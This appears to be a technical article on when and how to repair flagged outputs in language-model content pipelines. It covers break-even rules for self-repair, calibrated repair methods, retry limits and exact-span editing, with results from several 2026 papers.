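A high rejection rate doesn't show that the rejections were right. The reviewing agents unanimously rejected one report of a flaw that proved real after someone revived the report. Ten of them also unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test exposed that error, so where a test is possible, it is a better second check than more opinions.

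HackerOne also uses AI agents to close clear spam, duplicates and other simple cases, which make up nearly half of its volume. Lee writes that the company introduced the agents gradually, once they were more accurate than its baseline, but gives no accuracy figures. If the person who sent a report comments on its closure, a human analyst reviews it again.

A content pipeline has no such safeguard, because nobody objects when a second check wrongly dismisses a warning. The team should send a random sample of the dismissed warnings to a reviewer. Ten a day would give 200 labels in twenty days, enough to judge whether fewer than 16% of the dismissed warnings were about real defects, unless the true share is close to 16%.

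## Deciding whether a flagged item should be repaired

Many pipelines send a flagged item back to a language model, which looks for the error and returns a corrected version. This can work. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a draft answer that gives a company's research spending as $1,842 million, although the source table is in thousands. The repair changes only the unit.

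A repair can also make a correct answer wrong. In another of their examples, the task is to calculate the percentage change in capital spending, which rose from $1,142 million to $1,284 million. The draft correctly gives 12.4% (142 divided by 1,142). A model asked to check the draft divides by 1,284 instead and changes the answer to 11.1%.

### The break-even rule

To compare the two effects, Guo and colleagues list the separate facts that a complete answer must get right. Let s be the faulty share, meaning the share of those facts that the draft omits or gets wrong. A repair recovers a share f of the faulty facts (the recovery rate) and spoils a share d of the correct ones (the damage rate). On average it gains sf and loses (1 − s)d, so it pays when sf is at least (1 − s)d, which is the same as

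s ≥ d / (f + d)

The table applies this to the average rates of four repair methods the researchers tested on financial questions. The break-even points are only illustrations, because f and d vary by model and type of question.

| Repair method | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Break-even faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify and revise: one call checks the draft and corrects it | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% |
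| Three such reviews and a majority vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 36% |
| CoVE: the model answers check questions from the evidence, then revises | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% |
| RARR: the model compares claims with the evidence and changes as little as possible | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% |

With the generic verify-and-revise step, nearly half of an answer must be wrong before a repair is worth trying. RARR's break-even point is a third as high, and its lower damage rate accounts for more of the difference than its higher recovery rate. Giving verify-and-revise RARR's damage rate would lower its break-even point to 23%, while giving it RARR's recovery rate would lower it only to 33%.

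The rule also works for whole answers that are either right or wrong, with s as the error rate. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 freely downloadable models reconsider their answers without any new evidence. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because only 10.7% of its first answers were wrong, which was below its break-even point of 13.5%. On school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but it spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because 83% of its first answers were wrong.

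A repair step that improves a weak generator's output can therefore worsen a better generator's output, even if the step works as well as before. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, where most models started with high accuracy.

The rule treats a spoiled fact as being as bad as a missed one. If a spoiled fact is k times as bad, d becomes kd. With k = 3, the break-even point rises from 45% to 71% for verify-and-revise and from 15% to 34% for RARR.

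The same rule applies when the repair is repeated. If f and d stay the same in every round, the correct share moves towards f / (f + d), which is 55% for verify-and-revise, whether it starts above or below that level. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for loops that check and repair an answer several times. In a favorable test on mathematics problems, five rounds raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 87.5%. In a test with deliberately mismatched prompts, five rounds cut it from 70% to 11.6%. About a quarter of the damaging repairs in the second test still received a majority of the checking model's votes, so passing the check again is weak evidence that a repair worked.

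### Calibrated Answer Repair

The difficulty in using the rule is that nobody knows the faulty share of a new item. Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), which Guo and colleagues published in November 2026, estimates it first and then restricts what the repair may do. It has four steps:

1. **Probe.** The model reads the question, the evidence and the draft, and answers yes or no to five possible problems: an omission, a value attached to the wrong company, period or unit, an unsupported claim, a calculation error, and a misinterpretation. It changes nothing.
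2. **Gate.** A regression turns the five answers and some simple features of the text into an estimate of the faulty share. If the estimate is below the break-even point, the draft goes out unchanged.
3. **Targeted check.** The program finds the 50 most similar questions in a labeled set and selects checks that suit the errors models made on them. It also gives the model a pointer to the passage or part of the draft to inspect.
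4. **Limited edit.** The model may add up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words), or replace at most two stretches that make up no more than 20% of the draft. If it proposes no valid edit, the original stays.

The third step addresses a common failure of generic checking. One draft gives a company's 2023 net sales, $3,987.2 million, as the 2024 figure. The draft passes a generic check because that number appears in the income statement. A check of the reporting period, with a pointer to the correct column, would catch the error.

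This preparation takes a lot of labeled data. To measure f and d, the researchers repaired every draft in a calibration set of 910 to 6,251 questions per dataset, and repeated this for each model.

The tests of CAR used three sets of financial questions. FinRank requires a correct answer and a passage that supports it, Fin-RATE requires analysis across companies and years, and FinQA requires calculations. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

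| Questions | Model | Draft | Verify and revise | RARR | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRank | Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 23.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| FinRank | Qwen3-14B | 31.1 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| FinRank | Mistral-24B | 29.6 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| Fin-RATE | Qwen3-8B | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Fin-RATE | Qwen3-14B | 11.3 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Fin-RATE | Mistral-24B | 16.7 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
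| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 63.2 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| FinQA | Qwen3-14B | 68.4 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| FinQA | Mistral-24B | 70.2 | 69.7 | 72.3 | 73.0 |

CAR beat the untouched draft, verify-and-revise and CoVE in all nine settings. It beat RARR and the majority vote in eight, and lost to both on FinRank with Qwen3-14B. FinRank has only 135 test questions. CAR lost there by one question, and its two wins over RARR on FinRank were by two questions each. On the larger sets, CAR led RARR by less than one percentage point.

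CAR's clearer advantage over RARR is that it uses fewer tokens. It added an average of 5,343 tokens per question, compared with 8,240 for RARR and 11,960 for CoVE. A single verify-and-revise call added even fewer, at 3,417. CAR's total includes the probe, which runs on every question, and a repair call for the 54% of drafts that passed the gate.

Overall, CAR recovered 14.6% of the faulty facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. Most faults remained, and the best Fin-RATE score was only 20%, so repair can't replace a better generator. The damage rate is uncertain because a model judged whether each fact was right, and it disagreed with human labels on 8.2% of a sample of 400 decisions. That is far more than the difference in damage between CAR and RARR. The FinQA scores don't depend on that judge, because a program compares the final numbers.

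To find out which steps matter, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time.

| Version | FinRank, Qwen3-14B | FinQA, Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.6 | 73.0 |
| Same checks for every question | 31.9 | 72.1 |
| Repair every draft | 30.4 | 70.5 |
| No pointer | 28.9 | 70.3 |
| No limit on the edit | 27.4 | 69.0 |
| Untouched draft | 31.1 | 70.2 |

Without a limit on the edit, the method did worse than leaving every draft unchanged, even with the gate, the targeted checks and the pointer. A team that can't implement all of these parts should probably start with the pointer and the edit limit, which don't require an estimate of the share of drafts that are faulty.

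The gate helped in both tests, but its threshold may have been too strict, because the calibration trials may have understated how well the finished repair works. In those trials, break-even averaged 40% on FinRank, 44% on Fin-RATE and 54% on FinQA. The trials assigned checks at random and included unlimited rewrites, and they recovered only about 11% of faulty facts on average. The finished method recovered more on the test questions, even though it skipped nearly half of the drafts.

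### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

A repair that targets one claim can delete it, replace it with a sentence from the source or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared these three methods on RAGTruth, a set of model answers based on supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. A program then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, the verifier, compared each claim with the source and labelled 3,014 as unsupported.

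One flagged claim reads "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removes the prison term along with the date. Replacing it with the source's own sentence gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it gives "She could face 15 years in prison."

When a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the pipeline used a simpler action instead. Even under the rewriting policy, it rewrote only 913 of the 3,014 claims, replaced 459 and deleted 1,642. Three models then judged whether each complete answer still contained anything unsupported.

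| | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Fall in answers judged faulty, Qwen judge | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Fall in answers judged faulty, Llama judge | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Fall in answers judged faulty, Gemma judge | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

All three judges ranked the policies in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and keeping the least text. Their estimates of the size of the effect differ widely. Gemma found fault with more than 94% of the answers under every policy, so its scores could hardly show an improvement. The judges passed only 2% to 26% of the original answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

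Many of the repairs were unnecessary according to human labels, which the researchers could match to 6,921 claims. The verifier flagged 1,035 unsupported claims (86% of them) and 1,549 supported ones (27%), so only 40% of its warnings were right. Deleting every flagged claim is worthwhile only if an unsupported claim does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a supported claim does good. If the harm and good are equal, then by the break-even rule deletion is worthwhile only if more than 24% of claims are unsupported, and only 17% were.

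The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators had marked as entirely clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text of those answers on average.

Some of these edits may have been justified, because RAGTruth's original labels are incomplete. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that re-annotating 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured the verifier's precision against the original labels, so its real precision is probably higher than 40%. Yu and colleagues also published revised labels for the test set that the 916 answers come from.

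### Whether readers are better off

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Mulakkayala and colleagues asked readers whether the repaired answers were more useful. CAR's damage rate covers only the facts on each question's list, so a repair could remove a helpful explanation without changing the score. The RAGTruth comparison did not measure completeness, helpfulness or fluency, and the amount of text kept is a poor proxy for them. In one case, the pipeline replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence calling its menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and the new sentence was counted as text kept.

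Deletion can look especially good on a score that only penalizes errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that a filter can raise its factuality score by returning empty or noncommittal answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), only 17% to 60% of questions still had any answer after a filter was set to a 95% target for supported answers, depending on the model and the questions.

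A team choosing between the three policies should show people the original and repaired versions without saying which is which, and ask which they would use. The answer may depend on the type of content, since losing a sentence may not harm a quiz explanation, but a missing step can make the rest of a set of instructions useless.

### Confirming the warning first

If each flagged item is either sound or defective, the warning's precision p replaces the faulty share. At a precision of 40%, running verify-and-revise on every warning would do more harm than good at the rates above, because its break-even point is 45%. RARR would do more good than harm. Even a repair method that does more good than harm overall will spoil some sound items, which a reviewer can prevent by confirming each warning before the repair runs.

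Confirmation costs r per warning, the price of a review. It prevents damage to the sound items, which are a share 1 − p of those flagged. If releasing a defective item costs C, confirming first is worthwhile when

(1 − p)dC > r

With the earlier costs of C = 100 and r = 2, and a precision of 40%, this means a damage rate above 3.3%. Verify-and-revise has a damage rate of 6.7%, which is over that limit, and RARR has one of 2.4%, which is under it. Both rates are averages over all correct content, so they probably understate the risk for correct claims flagged by mistake, which a model has more reason to change.

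In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model answer 160 cardiology questions and a smaller one check every claim against the guidelines. The pipeline rewrote claims that failed the check, up to three times. When the researchers examined all 606 warnings by hand, they found that only 47% pointed to a real error.

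Many of these warnings were repeats, since the pipeline ran several times on each question. Among the distinct claims, 59 were real errors, and the rewrites fully corrected 38 of them. Another 75 were correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged, and the rewrites turned 15 of those into errors. That is a damage rate of 20%, about six times the limit above. The rewrites still corrected more claims than they damaged, but confirming the warnings first would have kept the 38 corrections and avoided the 15 new errors.

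A second model can help decide which flagged items to repair. When Masimov and colleagues gave the same warnings to a stronger model, it upheld 82% of the correct warnings and declined to uphold 52% of the mistaken ones. Repairing only the claims that both models rejected would have raised the share of justified repairs from 47% to 61%, but would have left 18% of the detected errors unrepaired.

A flag doesn't need to be confirmed before repair if the pipeline can reliably reject bad repairs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) studies models that translate word problems into formal specifications for a solver. When a model criticized and rewrote its own specifications, it broke 11.8% of the correct ones. The paper's method, which uses fixed tests to find faults and keeps a rewrite only if the tests then find fewer, broke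 1.3%. On the logic problems, the tests wrongly flagged 43% of the correct specifications, but the acceptance rule rejected 95% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer. Such tests are easier to write for formal specifications than for prose.

A team should therefore have a person confirm soft warnings before any repair, unless it has measured the damage from repairs in its own pipeline and found it small. To measure it, the team can run the repair on items whose warnings reviewers dismissed and have someone check the results. If the repair spoils none of 100 items, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its damage rate, just inside the limit in this example.

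## Regenerating only the flagged component

If a confirmed warning concerns one part of an item and a repair is worthwhile, the team can regenerate that part and leave the rest unchanged. This keeps the generator from introducing errors into the other parts. But those parts may depend on the regenerated one, so the team also needs to know what to check again.

### Components and what depends on them

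The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the item into components and store each one separately.
2. Record which components each one depends on.
3. Regenerate the flagged component, giving the generator the others as fixed text. A program then puts the stored components back together with the new one.
4. Recheck the new component and everything that depends on it, directly or through another component.
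5. Keep the new version only if the fault is gone and nothing that passed before now fails. Otherwise, restore the old version.

Schmidt's (2026) *ActuBench*, a benchmark for actuaries (specialists in insurance and pension risk), includes a question that shows why the dependencies matter. The natural logarithm of a random quantity X has mean 1.2 and variance 0.09, and the student must find the mean and variance of ln Y, where Y = 4X². Since ln Y = ln 4 + 2 ln X, the mean is 1.386 + 2.4 = 3.786 and the variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36.

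| Option | Mean | Variance | Mistake behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 3.786 | 0.36 | None |
| B | 2.4 | 0.36 | Leaves out ln 4 |
| C | 3.786 | 0.18 | Doubles the variance instead of quadrupling it |
| D | 5.172 | 0.36 | Adds ln 4 twice |

Suppose a check flags option C, and the generator replaces it with a mean of 3.786 and a variance of 0.09, the answer students would get if they forgot to change the variance. The stem and the key are still valid, because neither depends on C. The pipeline only has to check that the new option is wrong, plausible and different from the others, and that the explanation no longer describes the old one.

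Suppose the generator instead writes a new stem, with Y = X². The correct answer becomes a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.36, which is option B. The old key is now wrong, so students who calculate correctly lose the mark. A check of the new stem alone would find nothing wrong.

| Component that changes | What to recheck as well |
|---|---|
| Source notes | Everything |
| Stem | Key, distractors, explanation |
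| Key | Distractors, explanation |
| One distractor | The other options, for duplicates, and any explanation of that distractor |
| Explanation | Nothing else |

Some faults can be fixed in more than one place. If two options are correct, the generator can replace one of them or add a condition to the stem. Replacing the distractor is usually safer because little else in the question depends on it. The exception is a question with an option such as "none of the above", since whether that option is true depends on all the others.

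*InfoAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses a similar procedure for infographics. When a check finds a fault, such as an arrow pointing to the wrong part of a chart, a program follows the recorded dependencies to find everything a correction could affect. It accepts a correction only if no other critical requirement starts failing and everything outside the affected area that passed before still passes. If no correction qualifies, it restores the old version and allows a larger change, up to the whole infographic. In 120 cases, local repairs changed 12.4% of the canvas on average, compared with 67.3% for full regeneration. But repair raised the share of infographics that met every requirement only from 23.5% to 28.5%.

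Dependent components can also be regenerated instead of rechecked. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method for translating ordinary language into formal statements that regenerates every stage after the one it repairs. Doing the same makes sense for an explanation when the key has changed, because the old explanation supports the wrong answer. But after a minor rewording of the stem, regenerating sound distractors would risk introducing errors for no benefit.

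Copies of an item depend on it too. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), a method for correcting AI agents' stored information, withdraws everything derived from a faulty record until a replacement passes its checks. For a test question, that would include translations and printed answer sheets.

### Keeping or discarding items that fail again

Schmidt's pipeline, published in April 2026, writes the parts of each question in order of dependency. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its reasoning mode, writes the stem, key and explanation from notes on Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's o3 checks these for factual errors, ambiguity, missing assumptions and the wrong level of difficulty. Sonnet, without the reasoning mode, then writes three distractors, and o3 checks those for duplicates, implausible options and options that are also correct. The pipeline can therefore usually fix a faulty stem before writing any distractors that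 depend on it.

When o3 reports a fault, the model that wrote the component gets the report and one chance to repair it. o3 flagged about three in five items for a problem with the stem or key, and just under half of the sets of distractors. Roughly three quarters of the items with a flagged stem or key passed after the repair. The others, about 15% of all items, stayed in the collection with a flag. They also went on to the next model, which wrote distractors for stems that might still be faulty.

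Schmidt notes that o3 flagged far more items than the writing model did when it checked its own work. That doesn't show how many flags were right, and o3 also judged whether each repair had worked. Some indirect evidence suggests that few answer keys are wrong, since four models, including o3, each chose the marked answer on 98 of the 100 questions in the multiple-choice benchmark. This would be unlikely if many keys were wrong, unless the models shared the same mistakes.

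In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (May 2026), Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues describe a pipeline that generates questions from textbook chapters and limits what the generator may change when a question fails. If the only problem is invalid JSON, the generator may change the format but not the content. If the content is at fault, it may revise the stem, options and key, but must keep the concept and the type of thinking the question tests. The repaired question then goes through all the refinement steps again, and the pipeline discards it after three failed retries.

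Separating the two kinds of repair prevents unwanted changes to correct content. A missing bracket is a proven fault with an obvious correction, but a generator asked in general terms to fix the question might also change a correct answer key.

Of 2,080 draft questions, 1,890 passed the final verification at the first attempt, 116 passed after repair and the pipeline discarded 8. The published counts don't account for the other 66. These rates are not comparable with Schmidt's, because the questions had already been through several rounds of repair before the final verification. Experts then inspected a random sample of 202 finished questions and found 3 wrong answers, all involving a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor. More retries would not have caught these errors, because the questions had passed verification.

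Discarding loses little when so few questions reach that point, but in Schmidt's pipeline it would have removed about 15% of the items, perhaps including many of the hardest. Keeping them with a flag is reasonable if someone will read them later or users can filter them out.

### What to tell the generator

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares a generic request to try again with a specific description of the fault. VeriFin checks numerical answers about company accounts by recalculating them from the official filings. One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, which are the sum of $34,550 million and $27,601 million. If a model answers $57,467 million, the total for 2024, the generic request would tell it only to revise the incorrect calculation. The specific description would give the two figures for 2025 and explain that the total is their sum and that the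 answer is too low.

The next table shows the percentage of rejected wrong answers that each approach corrected on two sets of questions.

| Model | Questions | Generic, one attempt | Specific, first attempt | Specific, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling | 6.5 | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinanceBench | 0.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| Fin-o1-8B | XBRLFiling | 26.1 | 57.0 | 69.9 |
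| Fin-o1-8B | FinanceBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | XBRLFiling | 23.1 | 40.5 | 55.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | FinanceBench | 0.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Hall and colleagues call the results descriptive because the generic and specific retries used different subsets of the wrong answers, so some of the gap may come from easier cases. The diagnostics in the Apple example would also leave the model little to do except add two numbers, and most checks can't give that much help. Still, the gap is large on XBRLFiling for all three models, and a specific message takes almost no extra work if the check already records why it flagged the answer.

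For a distractor that duplicates the key, a useful message might read: "Option C is the same as the correct answer. Write a new wrong option based on a different mistake. Do not change the question, the correct answer or options B and D. If option C is not a duplicate, report that and change nothing." The last sentence allows for a false alarm. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, similarly tell the generator to treat reported faults as hypotheses and to ignore any that the evidence doesn't support.

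The message should also rule out repairs that avoid the flagged issue. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, doesn't let the repair step add unsupported assumptions or substitute an easier problem. If a problem refers to a theorem or formula missing from the text, the pipeline looks for it in verified source material. Problems whose missing content can't be found there are left out, because a generator would have to guess it.

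### When to start again

A repair keeps the approach of the old draft, which is a disadvantage if the approach itself is wrong. Tomihari and Ichikawa deal with this by generating three new candidates when all the existing drafts score poorly or too many of the judgments about them are uncertain:

- **Repair of the best draft:** the generator corrects the suspected faults and keeps the sound parts.
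- **Repair of the runner-up:** the generator does the same with the second-best draft, in case it is a better starting point.
- **New approach:** the generator looks for ways in which the best draft could fail, then solves the problem from scratch.

The pipeline removes duplicate candidates and those that fail basic tests. It then compares the rest with the original best draft, so a new version never replaces the old one automatically.

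In one programming task, the goal is to make the largest possible number by merging neighbors in a list, where a number can merge only into an equal or larger one on its right. For 2, 3, 7, 9, 3, the best result is 21, which requires merging 7 into 9 first. All five original drafts worked from left to right, combined 2, 3 and 7 into 12, and then had no merges left. Generating more drafts with the same prompt might well have repeated the mistake. The successful candidate used the reported failure to switch to merging from right to left.

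The method seldom solved a problem when all five original drafts were wrong. It produced and selected a correct program for 18 of 117 such problems with Gemma 4 31B and 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B. Gemma also chose a wrong program for 18 problems that already had a correct draft. The results don't separate the three kinds of candidate, so they can't show which kind a pipeline should try first.

Repair seems to work best when a draft is nearly right. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) tested this on 27 small programs for specialized AI chips, starting from versions that almost worked. One round of targeted repair fixed 18 of them, while three fresh attempts produced working versions of 11. The two methods overlapped on only 7 programs, so together they would have solved 22.

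The advantage of repair may disappear when drafts are less promising. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) tested two small models on 72 programming tasks and compared one fresh draft with one repair after a failed check. For Ornith 1.5 9B, fresh drafts solved 6 of the 18 failed tasks and repairs solved 1. For Gemma 4 E4B, fresh drafts solved 5 of the 23 failed tasks and repairs solved 6. Neither difference was statistically significant.

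A reasonable policy is to try a repair first if the check finds the fault in one component. The pipeline should start again if the idea of the question is wrong, or if a repair brings back the same fault. For a test question, starting again means writing a new stem, and therefore a new key, new distractors and a new explanation.

### How retries let hidden defects through

Every retry gives the check another chance to miss a defect. Let q be the share of an item's drafts that are defective, R the check's recall and F its false-alarm rate. A defective draft passes with probability 1 − R and a sound one with probability 1 − F, so

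share of passes that are defective = q(1 − R) / (q(1 − R) + (1 − q)(1 − F))

A check with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate passes 20% of defective drafts and 90% of sound ones. If 5% of the drafts answering an easy question are defective, 1% of all drafts are defective and pass, and 85.5% are sound and pass, so about 1.2% of the drafts that pass are defective. If 60% of the drafts answering a hard question are defective, those shares are 12% and 36%, so a quarter of the drafts that pass are defective.

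For any one question, this share is the same on the first attempt and the tenth. But easy questions usually pass early, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard, when the pipeline regenerates every question that fails.

| Attempt | Questions tried | Passes | Defective passes | Share of passes that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
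| 1 | 1,000 | 788 | 32 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 212 | 143 | 14 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 69 | 39 | 7 | 17% |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 22% |
| All, with no limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

With no limit, every question eventually passes and no warnings remain, but the number of hidden defects has risen from 32 to 59.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had models write 200 programs for each HumanEval task, accepted the first to pass the standard tests, and used stricter tests to check whether it was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, sharply for some models and slowly for others. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models shown, even with no penalty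 for extra attempts. These models are now old, but the calculation applies to any check that misses some defects.

Rykhtik's small experiment gives mixed support. According to its counts, 17 of Ornith's 54 first answers that passed were wrong (31%), compared with 8 of the 15 that passed on a retry (53%). For Gemma, 9 of the 49 first answers that passed were wrong (18%), compared with 2 of the 13 that passed on a retry (15%).

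The calculation also assumes that each new draft and each check is independent of the earlier ones. But a generator may repeat a mistake, and a check may miss the same type of fault every time. Retrying then tends to replace faults that the check can detect with faults that it can't. False alarms that recur on every sound draft also do harm, because the generator keeps rewriting a good question until it produces a simpler one that passes.

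### Setting a limit

Under the earlier cost rule, releasing the questions that pass after another attempt is better than discarding them only if the share that are defective is below V/(C + V), which is 16.7% with C = 100 and V = 20. That share is 9.5% for the second attempt and 17.2% for the third, so the pipeline should retry once and send the remaining 69 questions to a person.

The next table compares different limits for the 212 questions that failed at first. It shows how much better each policy is than discarding them all, assuming a review costs 2, generation is free, and the reviewer releases every sound draft and discards every defective one.

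| Policy | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Review at once | 1,256 |
| One retry, then review | 1,391 |
| Two retries, then review | 1,226 |
| Three retries, then review | 1,108 |
| Retry without limit, no review | 970 |

About 79% of the drafts that reach the reviewer after one retry are defective. This is above the 45% limit given earlier for a reviewer who misses one defect in five, so such a reviewer would do more harm than good by only choosing between release and discard. The reviewer should see all the failed drafts and their warnings, which may reveal that the source is unclear or that the check keeps making the same mistake. A subject expert can then rewrite the question, or the team can drop it.

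The pipeline should also record how many attempts each released item needed. If reviewers have time to read some of the items that passed, they should start with those that needed a retry, which in this example are more than twice as likely to be defective as those that passed on the first attempt. Labeling a random sample from each attempt will help the team decide how many retries to allow.

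## Applying a small edit and verifying it

Regenerating one component still replaces all the text inside it. If a four-sentence explanation contains one wrong number, regenerating it could introduce errors into the three sentences that were sound. A small edit changes only the flagged words, and a program can confirm that everything else stayed the same.

### Correcting one wrong figure

Suppose a generator has written this invented passage for a reading exercise, using a table of library statistics as its source:

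> The town library lent 40,000 books in 2023 and 56,000 in 2024. A second branch opened that spring. Lending rose by 40%, so the council extended the opening hours.

The table gives 46,000 for 2024. A check has flagged the figure, and a reviewer has confirmed the warning. The repair then takes eight steps:

1. Take the exact span from the warning record. Here it is "56,000".
2. Ask the generator for a replacement for that span and nothing else. The prompt contains the passage, the span, the reason for the warning and the row of the table, and it allows the answer "no change". The generator returns "46,000".
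3. Count how often the old text occurs in the passage. "56,000" occurs once, so the edit can go ahead. If it occurred twice, the program would need a longer span. If it did not occur at all, the passage has probably changed since the check ran.
4. Let a program swap the old text for the new.
5. Compare the two versions. If the old passage consists of A, the span and B, the new one must consist of A, the replacement and B, with A and B identical to the last character. The program should also refuse a replacement much longer than the span, in case the generator has returned a whole sentence.
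6. Look for other text that depends on the figure, and edit it in the same way.
7. Rerun every check on the whole passage, including the ones it passed before.
8. Show a person both versions with the changes marked, next to the source.

The sixth step matters here because the passage also gives a percentage. A rise from 40,000 to 46,000 is 15%, so the "40%" that matched the wrong figure is now incorrect. A script can recalculate the percentage. The span for this second edit should be "by 40%", since "40" alone also matches the start of "40,000". If either edit fails, the program should restore the original passage.

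| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 40,000 books in 2023 and 56,000 in 2024 | 40,000 books in 2023 and 46,000 in 2024 |
| Third sentence | Lending rose sharply, by 40% | Lending rose sharply, by 15% |

A script can't decide whether a rise is still "sharp" after an edit changes it to 15%. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests how well models carry a factual change like this through a research paper. Changing "215 documents" to "80 documents" may also require changes to "medium-scale" or "a few hundred items", and a model can correct the number but leave those phrases alone. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) studies the same problem in documents that people write in conversation with a model, and recommends a method that uses four model calls to generate candidate revisions and select among them. For a short passage, a reviewer can read the whole text instead, so the before-and-after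 view should include the unchanged sentences.

### A similar procedure for research papers

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that edits AI-drafted research papers. The model specifies a range of up to 40 lines and writes new text for it. The tool accepts the edit only if the document still compiles and every citation and experimental number appears in the paper's records. Otherwise, it keeps the last good version.

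In the library passage, such a check would reject 46,500 because it is not in the table. But it would accept a sentence that swapped the 2023 and 2024 figures, since both figures are in the table. The reviewer therefore needs to see the source as well as the two versions.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles and had the model Qwen3.7-plus propose one edit for each of the 192 cases. The program accepted 144. All 48 failures involved two kinds of fault that the model tried to fix by deleting a line. It sent an empty replacement, which the program did not allow, so an edit format needs an explicit way to delete text. Of the 144 accepted edits, 9 did not fix the fault and 8 changed or lost an unrelated sentence about the number of layers in a neural network. A range of 40 lines makes these unrelated changes possible, and comparing each edit against the exact flagged span would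 have caught them.

### Finding the right place

Some editing tools already work by exact replacement. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a command that takes the old text and the new text from the model. The old text must match the file exactly, including its spacing.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared this method with other ways of telling a program where to make an edit. The test used 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit set in advance. Althoubi then moved lines or changed indentation to imitate a file that had changed since the model read it.

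| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly, with no error message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Old text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| The most similar text in the file | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases the program refused the edit. A refusal does little harm because the pipeline can read the current text and request the edit again, while an edit in the wrong place may go unnoticed until a reader finds it. Content pipelines that freeze an item during repair should also have fewer refusals than this test did.

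Exact matching is safe only if the program rejects ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let the program use the first match, 2% of the edits went to the wrong place. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 edits failed, all because the old text occurred more than once and the program rewrote the first occurrence. The paper notes that such repetition is common in prose.

Matching by similarity is riskier for linked edits, such as the two in the library passage. When an edit had several parts, each with less surrounding text to match, 39% went wrong without triggering an error message.

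None of these methods can tell whether the new text is right. They establish only that it went where the model intended.

### Over-editing

Without such limits, models asked to fix one fault often change much more. Zhu, Lim and Kan measured this tendency on 400 short Python programs in *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026). They planted one or two small bugs in each working program, so they knew that the smallest fix was to undo what they had planted. Half the programs needed only one token changed (here a word, number or symbol), and none needed changes to more than two lines.

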